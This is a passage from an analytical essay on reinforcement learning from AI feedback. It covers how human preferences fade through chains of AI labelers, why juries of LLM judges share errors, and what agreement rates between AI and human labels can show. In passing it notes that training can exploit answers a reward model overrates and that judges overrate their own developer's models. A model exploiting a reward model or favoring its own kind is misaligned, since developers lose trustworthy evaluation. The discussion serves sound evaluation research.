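m_(k+1) = p · m_k + (1 − p)(1 − m_k)

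Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives 2m_(k+1) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2m_k − 1). The chain starts with a perfect match, so m_0 = 1 and

m_k = (1 + (2p − 1)^k) / 2

The table compares this with Hooper's figures.

| Links | p = 5/6, Hooper | p = 5/6, two-valued label | p = 100/106, Hooper | p = 100/106, two-valued label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
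| 4 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The two methods give nearly the same figure over one or two links. Over many links, Hooper's figure approaches zero. A two-valued label that was almost always wrong would be very informative, because a developer could reverse it. The correct figure approaches 0.5, where the label is no better than a coin toss.

The label's lead over chance, (2p − 1)^k, measures how much of the original judgment remains. With p at 100/106, this lead falls below half after six links, while Hooper's certainty took twelve links to fall that far. A label can therefore match its source more often than Hooper's figure suggests and still lose its value as evidence sooner. Agreement rates between labelers give rough estimates of p.

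The last label can match the first and still be wrong. If the annotator who gave the first label is right with probability q, her judgment acts as one more link, and the last label is right with probability (1 + (2q − 1)(2p − 1)^k) / 2. With q = 0.8, p = 0.9 and k = 3, that is about 0.65. This probability can never exceed q, so Locke's limit holds for a chain of this kind.

### Probable labels that owe little to people

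Real links seldom err equally in both directions. Take the judgment that the longer of two answers is better, and suppose that each model in a chain leans toward length. It outputs "yes" with probability a if the previous judgment was "yes", and with probability b if it was "no". If the previous judgment was "yes" with probability x, the next one is "yes" with probability

b + (a − b)x

Let a be 0.95 and b be 0.4. If the person at the start preferred the longer answer, the next three labels are "yes" with probabilities 0.95, 0.92 and 0.91. If she preferred the shorter one, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.62 and 0.74, so the third label favors length about three times in four even though she did not. The difference her preference makes shrinks to 0.17 by the third label, because each link multiplies that difference by a − b, which is 0.55.

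A developer who sees only that third label learns very little about her. If she was equally likely to choose either answer, a final "yes" raises the probability that she chose the longer one from 0.5 to 0.55. A final "no" is rarer and more informative, since it lowers that probability to 0.26.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) named this effect in *Fading Foundations*. They show that in an endless series of merely probable reasons, each resting on the next, the influence of the starting point normally sinks to zero, but the conclusion can remain quite probable. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had argued that the probability of the conclusion would itself sink to zero.

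Their example is a bacterium called Barbara. A bacterium has a certain trait with probability a = 0.99 if its mother had it and b = 0.04 if she did not. If an ancestor had the trait with probability 0.7, and 25 generations lie between them, Barbara has it with probability 0.774. If the ancestor's probability was 0.95, Barbara's is 0.840. With 100 generations in between, the figures are 0.799 and 0.801. As the number of generations grows, both approach b / (1 − a + b) = 0.8, which does not depend on the ancestor's probability.

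The starting point can keep some influence if the links come close enough to perfect copying. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the links get closer to perfect the farther back they are, and about half of the starting point's influence remains however long the chain becomes. But if the links are identical and slightly imperfect, that influence fades toward zero as the chain grows, so the uniformity that reassured Hume isn't enough to preserve the evidence.

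If the foundation contributes so little, the conclusion must get its support elsewhere, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg attribute that support to the links taken together. That makes sense for Barbara, because in their story laboratory experiments had established how often the trait passes from mother to daughter. It also makes sense for a chain of reasons in which the truth of each statement makes the next more likely.

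In a chain of labelers, a bias toward length makes models favor longer answers more often, but it doesn't make those judgments more likely to be correct. Once the human influence has faded, only the models' own tendencies remain, and a developer needs a reason to think these lead to good answers. Calibrating the labels against careful human judgments would provide one, but the human warrant would then come almost entirely from the calibration rather than from the annotators at the start of the chain.

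### When support must dwindle

Philosophers say that evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim more probable. Confirmation doesn't always carry through a chain. Roche and Shogenji give an example in *Dwindling Confirmation*. Learning that a card is a heart makes it more likely to be a red jack, and learning that it is a red jack makes it more likely to be a diamond, but learning that it is a heart rules out its being a diamond.

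Roche and Shogenji prove that, under a condition called screening off, evidence for one claim also supports the later claims in a chain, but more weakly at each step. The condition holds when the evidence affects each later claim only through the claim before it, so once we know whether a claim is true, the evidence makes no further difference to the claims after it. Suppose Jones says that Smith reported a miracle. His statement supports the claim that Smith reported one, gives less support to the claim that the miracle happened, and less still to the claim that God exists.

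The proof also requires that no claim in the chain logically entails its neighbor. Given that, the result holds on all thirteen measures of support that Roche and Shogenji collected from the literature. They add that the result sets no minimum loss, so support might dwindle only slightly at each step. The data-processing inequality, a related theorem in information theory, shows that under the same condition a later stage carries, on average, no more information about the source than an earlier stage.

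Support need not weaken along a chain if the evidence also supports the last claim directly. If someone learns that a card is either a face card or the ace of hearts, the probability that it is a heart rises only from 1/4 to 4/13, but the probability that it is a king, a queen or the ace of hearts rises from 9/52 to 9/13. The evidence supports this last claim without relying on the intermediate claim that the card is a heart.

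Human judgment can also reach a reward model through pretraining. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, which has already absorbed a great deal of human writing, so the theorem doesn't show that human judgment as a whole must lose influence. If the reward model instead began with random settings and learned only from AI labels, whatever the annotators had contributed could reach it only through those labels. The theorem may still apply to the choices of particular annotators, if those choices were used to train only the AI labeler.

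The second route doesn't always help, because human writing contains bad advice as well as good. Roche and Shogenji show that support still dwindles if whatever bypasses the middle step only counts against the later claim.

### From annotators to later models

In RLAIF a human judgment can pass through four links before it affects a later generation of models.

| Link | How the judgment passes on | What can go wrong |
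|---|---|---|
| Annotators to AI labeler | The labeler generalizes from choices about other pairs | It learns a habit that merely accompanied good choices, such as favoring length |
| AI labeler to reward model | The reward model fits its scores to the AI labels | It misses distinctions that few of the labels reflect |
| Reward model to final model | Training makes high-scoring answers more likely | It finds answers that the reward model overrates |
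| Final model to later models | Developers train on its answers or its labels | Its habits become part of the data |

If each link preserved a preference with probability 0.9 and erred independently, agreement with the annotators would be 0.90 after the first link, then 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70. After the fourth link, the margin over chance would be about 41% of what it was before the first link. These numbers only illustrate the formula, and real links depart from its assumptions in at least two ways.

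Errors along the chain are seldom independent. Suppose the labeler and the reward model both favor longer answers. Where the labeler has wrongly picked the longer of two answers, the reward model will probably repeat the mistake, and it will reverse few of the other labels. The final scores may then match the annotators' choices more often than the formula predicts. But the remaining errors all favor longer answers, and later links will not cancel them.

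The other is that training the final model involves searching for answers the reward model rates highly, rather than copying the reward model's judgments. A reward model that overrates only a few unusual answers may do more damage than one would expect from its error rate, because training can make those answers common.

### Why a chain can also gain

Locke's limit applies to a report that rests on one witness. An AI labeler has usually learned from thousands of people, so it is more like someone who has heard many witnesses.

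Suppose that n labels bear on the same question. Each contains an individual error, which varies from one annotator to another with variance σ², and a shared error s, which is the same for everyone. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, the average of the labels has an expected squared error of

s² + σ²/n

Suppose the shared error s is 0.1 and the individual noise σ is 0.5. One label has an expected squared error of 0.26. Averaging a hundred labels reduces it to 0.0125, and averaging ten thousand reduces it to just above 0.01. More labels can't reduce it below 0.01, because averaging reduces the individual noise but not the shared error.

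A reward model does something similar when it fits many labels on similar pairs, so it may judge better than its typical annotator. But if nearly all the annotators came from places where it's rude to ask for money directly, more labels from similar annotators will only make the model more confident in their view.

Hooper's figures for agreeing witnesses need the same correction as his figures for chains. Suppose two labelers compare two answers, each equally likely beforehand to be the better one, and each labeler is independently right five times in six. When the labelers agree, they are right with probability 25/26, slightly less than Hooper's 35/36.

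Hooper's boldest example fails for preference labels. He imagined ten separate lines of tradition, each reduced to half certainty, and calculated that their agreement would restore certainty to 1023/1024. But a two-valued label that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so agreement among ten of them is no evidence that they are right. His reasoning suits detailed stories better because independent storytellers rarely invent the same falsehood, while any two wrong preference labels on the same pair must match. If each of the ten lines had twelve links, each correct with probability 100/106, each line would end up right about 62% of the time. The odds in favor of the answer they agreed on would then be about 124 to 1, compared with Hooper's 1,000 to 1.

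All of these sums require independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish to measure what happens without independence. If n voters' errors have an average correlation ρ, their votes carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at zero, a hundred votes count as a hundred. With ρ at 0.2, they count as about 4.8, and no number of voters can bring the total above 1/ρ, which is 5.

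### Juries of models

Some developers have several AI labelers vote on each pair, or keep only the pairs on which most labelers agree. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) audited four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four releases of a model from MiniMax, and found that such juries gain little.

In some of the juries, a single model voted several times, with some randomness in its output. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes by Kish's formula. The correlation was lower for MiniMax, at 0.66 to 0.71.

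Yang and colleagues give the example of the smallest Qwen3 model, which was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is an odd choice, because a model that is wrong more often than right would do worse with more votes if they were independent, falling to about 43% with five. Their predictions of a jury's accuracy on LLMBar are better evidence. These were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, but by only 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation.

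Mixing different models didn't restore independence either. Better judges were less biased, but the newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 32% for the smallest Qwen3. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points when a weak judge faced a strong one. However, their program recorded an "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and they didn't log how often this happened, so they don't attribute the gain to the debate itself.

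Kohli assembled a more varied jury of nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority label counted as the right answer. The nine models' votes held about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Together the models were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

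The result was similar for preference pairs, where nine judges provided only as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge scored 95.5% against the jury's 92.7%. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step on the sentence task, their errors became slightly more alike.

For human panels, Kohli estimates between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This comparison somewhat favors people, because their own majority defined the correct answer. It also treats annotators as interchangeable. If the comparison is roughly right, people also share many errors, though fewer than the models do.

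In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

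Any model that grades another marks a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models for this reason, especially those from the judge's own developer.

Newer models still tend to make the same errors as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 as preference judges. On 400 pairs from a standard test, each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the judges were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

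Some of this shared error may come from wrong reference labels. If a label is wrong, three good judges will all disagree with it and seem to make the same mistake. Suppose that 2% of the reference labels on the standard test were wrong in this way and that the judges' other errors were independent. Judges with 92% accuracy would then show a correlation of about 0.23, which is roughly 40% of the measured 0.56.

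Weaker judges can add independence without adding much accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, which roughly doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the standard test, the mixed jury was right 91.5% of the time, which was better than the six alone but worse than the 93.3% scored by a jury of GPT, Claude and Grok. On the safety pairs, the mixed jury was the most accurate of those they compared.

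Other tests from 2026 had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no panel on which a jury reliably beat its best member. It also found that on 82 of 83 confident errors by a decision model called Jev, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a much smaller test, found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share confident errors, and lists flawed questions as a possible cause.

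To identify and use the best judge, a developer needs answers he already trusts. Without them, a jury at least protects him from picking the worst. But if nine labelers choose A for the loan pair, he should count this as roughly two votes. Models that learned from much the same writing resemble Locke's hundreds of authors who all cite one witness, although Hossain and colleagues stress that their experiments don't identify the cause of the correlation. Keeping only the pairs on which the models agree removes disagreement but leaves their shared errors, so the developer needs a source outside the jury, such as a human sample, to correct them.

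### Training on AI labels again

A model trained on AI labels may label the data for its successor, and each such round adds links to the chain. If every round multiplies the influence of the original human choices by 0.55, as in the example with a at 0.95 and b at 0.4, about a quarter of one percent is left after ten rounds. If a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, about 82% is left. Many rounds of nearly faithful labeling can therefore reduce that influence less than two rounds of careless labeling.

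Averaging makes the loss of warrant harder to notice. Each new model smooths out random errors in the labels it learned from, so the labels may become more consistent from round to round. A bias toward longer answers survives the smoothing, and it can grow if each model adds a little of its own. Suppose a reward model scores A 0.4 above B, a longer answer, and each round shifts the scores by 0.15 in B's favor. After three rounds B is ahead by 0.05, although no single round changed much. If each model inherits the bias without adding to it, the scores shift once and then stay the same.

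Hossain and colleagues tested something close to a single round. They trained three small open models on preferences using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and used each model as a judge with two different prompts. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this training didn't make their errors more alike. But the errors of two trained judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Successive models from one company may have much more in common than these three unrelated models, and we can't tell from one round whether a lean would build up over ten.

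New human labels can stop the fading. Suppose that in every round a share h of the labels comes from people, while the rest come from the previous model, and that the new model gives all labels equal weight. After many rounds, the difference that people's choices make to the label settles at

h / [1 − (1 − h)(a − b)]

When a − b is 0.55 and humans supply 10% of the labels (h), about 0.20 of the influence remains for as long as the developer continues to collect those labels. Without new human labels, none would remain.

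## How often AI labels match human ones, and for what reasons

Developers usually test an AI labeler by its agreement rate, the share of items on which it gives the same label as a person. A labeler that is worse than the people it is compared with can have the same rate as one that is much better, so a high rate alone doesn't show that the labeler can stand in for people.

### What an agreement rate can prove

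Suppose people pick the better answer 80% of the time, and an AI labeler gives the same label as a single annotator on 78% of pairs. The labeler may have learned to reproduce annotators' choices, mistakes included, and depart from them only through random noise. It is then right when it reproduces a correct choice or happens to reverse a wrong one:

0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22 ≈ 0.67

Alternatively, the labeler may judge the answers for itself, so that its errors have nothing to do with the annotators' errors. If it is right with probability a, the two labels match when both are right or both are wrong:

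0.80a + 0.20(1 − a) = 0.78

This gives a value of about 0.97 for a. The same agreement rate therefore fits a labeler that is right 67% of the time and one that is right 97% of the time. The full range runs from 58%, for a labeler that repeats every human mistake and adds others of its own, to 98%, for one that never shares a mistake with the annotators.

To find out which kind of labeler he has, a developer must establish which label was right on the pairs where the labeler and the annotators disagree. That requires a better source for the right answer than one annotator's choice, and there is no obvious one for the loan pair.

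The problem disappears when the labels are meant to extend the designers' judgment and the designers label the test pairs themselves. Then 78% agreement means the labeler is right 78% of the time.

### Human agreement as the yardstick

No labeler can match everyone, because people disagree with each other. Researchers therefore compare the AI's agreement rate with the rate at which two people agree. In the example, two annotators who are each right on 80% of pairs and err independently agree on 0.80² + 0.20² = 68% of pairs, so a labeler that matches single annotators on 78% agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. The AI's rate can exceed the human one because a labeler that was always right would match single annotators on 80% of pairs.

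Comparing agreement rates does not reveal mistakes that people share. Two annotators who both favor longer answers will often agree with each other and with an AI labeler that has the same habit, but their agreement does not show that the longer answers were better.

Comparing AI and human agreement rates can also make the AI look better than it is, because many studies compare the AI with the majority of several people but compare the people with one another individually. A majority of three annotators who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time. Another annotator of the same quality would match that majority on 74% of pairs, but would match a single colleague on only 68%. An AI labeler that was also right 80% of the time would therefore appear six points better than a human when it was equally accurate.

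In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts' scores had an average correlation of only 0.158 with one another, whereas the AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average. If all pairs of experts were about equally correlated, one expert's scores would have a correlation of roughly 0.34 with the average of the other fifteen. The AI still matched the experts' average much better than a typical expert would, but by less than the published figures suggest.

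Agreement also depends on how often labelers would match by chance. If two graders each fail 5% of replies at random, they agree 90.5% of the time without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The careless graders get a kappa of 0. When each answer wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56.

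### The first comparisons

Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 relabel pairs that people had already compared. With a simple prompt, its labels matched the human ones on 76.1% of summary pairs. Detailed instructions and a request to reason first raised this to 78.0%, but adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered it to 69.8%. The best prompts reached 69.1% agreement on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness.

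They compared the 78.0% with an earlier estimate that two people agree 73–77% of the time on such summaries, and concluded that the labeler did well. The comparison favors the labeler, because they had kept only the summary pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, and people probably agree more often on those pairs too.

The performance of models trained on these labels is better evidence. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summarizer to a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, and the RLHF summarizer 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue, and neither figure differed significantly from an even split.

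Evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the model with fine-tuning alone. Yet the AI labeler had matched the human harmlessness labels on at most 72.1% of pairs. Some of its disagreements with those labels may therefore have been improvements. The AI labels may also have favored bland replies, since evaluators judged each reply by itself and a reply can be harmless without being useful.

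A labeler can match people rather poorly and still be useful. The smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with annotators on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but evaluators preferred the model trained on its labels to the fine-tuned model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the largest labeler. The agreement rate on single pairs may understate how useful the labels are together, because random errors partly cancel, though errors the labels share do not.

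Later studies still use figures from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions and cast about 3,000 votes. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two people.

Those figures leave out ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. These exclusions remove about a third of the comparisons with GPT-4, probably the hardest third. With them included, the rates fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement also rose from 70% when the two chatbots were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. In RLAIF, both answers in a pair often come from the same model, so the 70% is a better guide to what a developer should expect.

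Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have pointed out things they had missed, or they may have had no settled preference and accepted a fluent argument. Either way, people's labels are a poor independent check on an AI if they have already read its verdict.

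### Newer tests on preference pairs

Later studies have mostly found about the same level of agreement on pairs, though with stronger models and harder material. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of replies to people with dementia. An AI judge scored the replies for quality of care, and the reply it scored higher counted as its choice. With ties as a third option, the AI matched the human majority on 81.3% of pairs (kappa 0.64). *SABER-Math* (2026) asked which of two texts was more relevant to a mathematical query. Across 200 pairs, the AI agreed with human annotators 78.0% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement reached 86.3% on pairs that were far apart in the final ranking, much as it had risen with the quality gap in 2023.

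Neither result is strong evidence about close calls such as the loan pair. An average over easy and hard pairs depends on how many of each the researchers included, and a human baseline from one set of pairs doesn't carry over to another. *MindTailor* (2026), which compares chatbots that give emotional support, nevertheless uses the 63% and 81% from 2023 as its reference points. People may agree more or less often about emotional support than about those 80 questions, and finding out would require a new count.

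Some developers check AI labels against other AI labels instead of human ones. The preference pairs in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) came from an AI judge's annotations. When other AI judges annotated the same material, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2% reversed, so any of these judges would have produced nearly the same training data. This agreement can't show whether lawyers would have chosen the same answers, because models share many of their errors.

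*LLMAdBench* (2026) compared AI judges with people on chatbot answers that contain advertising. Eight judges, none trained for the task, agreed with one another on 69–73% of pairs. Their majority vote predicted human choices less accurately than a single small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on human preferences for such answers. This is some of the most direct evidence that new human labels can contain information that AI labelers lack, even collectively. Advertising in chatbot answers is fairly new, so older human writing may contain little about how people react to it.

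### Grading against a rubric or a known answer

Many of the agreement rates people cite come from rubric grading, in which a labeler answers one narrow question about a single answer, such as whether answer B flatters the user. Preference labeling requires an overall comparison of two answers. An AI labeler might agree with people that B flatters the user and still disagree with them about whether the flattery makes B worse than A.

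*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, using rules against such things as flattery and claiming a human life. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether each reply broke a given rule, and two people checked each reply in a sample. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate from 1 to 5 how far chatbots' replies endorsed restricting a right, and two graduate students rated 100 of the same replies. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students and three recent models graded AI-written analyses of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The graders could see the court's reasoning.

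| Check | AI with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 90 replies | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 180 further replies | 82.2%, kappa 0.65 | 86.7%, kappa 0.73 |
| Samway and colleagues, 100 replies | 80% with one student, 62% with the other | 56%, kappa 0.43 |
| Raina and colleagues, 22 cases, thoroughness from 1 to 5 | Rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average | Krippendorff's alpha 0.09 |

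The second EUDAIMONIA check is more informative than the first because it covered nine rules equally. Claude matched people on 97.5% of comparisons about invented personal details but only 70% of those about flattery, where two people agreed with each other 90% of the time. Judging whether praise is excessive takes tact, as does judging the loan pair. Agreement also varied by model, with Gemini 3.1 Pro matching people on 79.4% of the same 180 replies and GPT-5.4 on 71.7%. Claude had an advantage because Huang, Zhu and colleagues had revised the rubrics until Claude's verdicts fitted their own reading of the rules.

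In the human-rights study, the AI agreed with the two students on 80% and 62% of replies, while the students agreed with each other on 56%. If the students' disagreements with the AI were independent, both would have matched the AI on about 50% of replies (0.80 × 0.62), and they would have agreed on a few percent more where they differed from it in the same way. The total is close to the observed 56%. This is consistent with the AI capturing most of what the two students' ratings had in common, although two students and 100 replies are limited evidence.

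Raina and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from the court cases, that the models can't replace human graders. Their three AI judges agreed with one another much more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09 (alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance), but matched the students' average only weakly. They conclude that the models shared a pattern of their own and that "reliability is not validity."

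The low human figure makes this conclusion less certain. Most scores were 4 or 5, which left little variation to agree about, and the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. If 0.09 measures how reliable one student's score is, the average of three has a reliability of only about 0.23. Even an AI judge that perfectly tracked what the students had in common would then correlate at only about 0.48 with their average, so the best judge's 0.33 looks less poor. The models' agreement with one another still needs an explanation, and a shared bias is a plausible one.

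In healthcare, too, how often AI judges match experts depends partly on how much the experts agree with one another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which agreement between AI judges and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. In one of them, the same judge scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82–0.93 on easier, structured tasks, such as checking documentation, and 0.47–0.71 on diagnosis and safety, which are harder and where physicians agreed with one another only slightly more than they did with the AI.

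For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues had three law-trained annotators answer 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion follows a law's text or its purpose. Two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time (kappa 0.474), and leading models agreed with individual annotators about as often. Models agreed with the annotators most on the same five questions where the annotators agreed most with each other, and every model answered "hard to say" more often when the annotators were split.

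That last result is encouraging for preference labels. If a labeler is less certain when people disagree, it could assign a probability of about 0.6 to answer A in the loan pair when 60% of people prefer it. That would preserve information that a majority label discards. But these annotators were classifying what a judge had written, and a model's uncertainty may reflect the difficulty of a classification better than the closeness of a preference.

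People and models may use different grading criteria even when a correct answer is available. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared how medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded open answers against a reference answer, and reported a kappa of 0.649 between them. Where they disagreed, the experts tended to look for errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, whereas the AI relied more on how closely the wording resembled the reference.

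### Whose labels the AI matches

An overall agreement rate can also hide how much better an AI labeler matches some groups of people than others. If a labeler matches 85% of the labels from a group that supplies four-fifths of the data, and 60% of the labels from everyone else, its overall rate is 80%, which greatly overstates how well it can stand in for the smaller group.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared AI judges with the full spread of labels in each group of annotators, and found that judges given no information about the annotators tended to match White, college-educated ones. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern in judgments of what is reasonable in legal settings. The models' answers were closer to those of men than women, White than non-White respondents, people over 45 than younger people, and people with a degree than those without. Strong differences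 on single questions were fairly rare, so the pattern comes mainly from small differences across many questions.

Telling the judge whose views to represent doesn't reliably help. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, describing a group in the prompt seemed to make little difference on average because it moved the judge closer to some groups and further from others, often minorities. Models trained to follow instructions had this problem, and so did larger models.

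The skew, like that of an unrepresentative pool of annotators, matters more when labels are meant as evidence of what the public prefers than when they extend the designers' taste. But a developer can recruit different annotators more easily than change whose writing and judgments shaped a model.

### Whether matching labels rest on matching reasons

When an AI and a human prefer the same answer, this is better evidence that they will agree on future pairs if they also prefer it for the same reason. If one chose the answer for its candor and the other for its brevity, they will disagree when a long, candid answer is paired with a short, evasive one.

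*JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests that people differ more in how they weigh an answer's qualities than in how they perceive them. For example, people who split 60–40 between two answers would probably nearly all agree that one is more direct and the other warmer, but disagree about how much directness and warmth should count. Human raters agreed on 1,003 of 1,087 judgments (92%) about which of two answers had more of some attribute, but on only 246 of 396 (62%) about which answer was better overall. These rates are not typical, because 21 of the 23 cases were ones with disagreement.

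In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and models give the same reasons for the same moral judgments. They chose 500 short items from the existing ETHICS test, 100 from each of five areas: everyday morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Seven models and three people from a pool of five labeled each item. In three of the areas, the people and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list.

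Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.3–88.9% of items, and two people agreed with each other on 88.1%. Despite the similar figures, the models are probably somewhat behind people, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. If the annotators' errors were independent, a fourth annotator would have matched the majority about 93% of the time.

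For everyday morality, labelers who judged an action wrong could pick one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises or showing respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two labelers by dividing the number of principles both picked by the number at least one of them picked. If one picks harm and promises and the other picks promises and respect, the overlap is one-third. They used the same measure for principles in the items on duties and excuses, and simple agreement where labelers had to pick a single reason.

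| Reasons compared | People with people | People with models | Leading models with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality, principles | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Duties and excuses, principles | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Duties and excuses, main reason | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Justice, main reason | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

A person who wants a labeler to share her principles would do only slightly better with another person (0.42) than with a model (0.35). This small gap between the first two columns weakens the claim that models judge for very different reasons than people do. The second column includes four smaller open models, so it doesn't show how the leading models alone compare with people.

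The leading models overlap with one another more than people do. Their overlap on everyday morality is 0.69, which is 0.27 higher than the overlap among people. That difference is nearly four times the 0.07 gap between people's overlap with one another and their overlap with models. When annotators apply different principles, one person's attention to a consideration can offset another's neglect of it. If three models all neglect the same consideration, none of them offsets the omission, and their agreement will make it look like consensus.

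In the items about duties and excuses, people cited keeping promises more often than any other principle, and it made up 26.9% of their mentions. Models cited it much less and favored principles about harm, respect and justice. This difference could affect labels for the loan pair, because a loan between friends involves a promise to repay. Someone who focuses on that promise has a reason to prefer A, which asks for the money, while someone who thinks first about respecting the friend's feelings may prefer B. A labeler could therefore agree with people on nearly nine in ten moral questions and still disagree with them about this pair.

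One item shows that labelers who agree on a verdict for different reasons could disagree on a similar case. One person asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and another replies, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since a stolen car has nothing to do with how one pays a toll. All the models called it morally wrong. If the driver had said that he bought the car last week, a labeler that looks for relevance would still reject the excuse, but one that looks for wrongdoing would no longer have a reason to.

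Across these items, people's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The verdicts sometimes differed too. All three annotators thought a man who sold a customer a nice truck could reasonably expect the customer to speak well of him, but the leading models disagreed.

A developer couldn't have found these differences from the labels alone. Claude and Gemini matched the human majority almost equally often, at 88.9% and 88.7%, but the distribution of reasons was much closer to the human one for Claude than for Gemini. The study is clearly limited, though, because its five annotators share a broadly Central European background, its authors selected the items for moral substance, and it used only one way of prompting the models.

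A labeler's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its choice. Machidon and colleagues say this about the models and treat the models' reasons only as what they express. The same caution applies to people, who will sometimes defend an answer they rejected minutes earlier if someone tells them they chose it. People's reasons may overlap little partly because of how they filled in the form, while models' reasons may overlap more because the models share a habit of explanation. A developer can find out what a labeler responds to only by changing the answers and checking whether the label changes.

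### Position, length and self-preference

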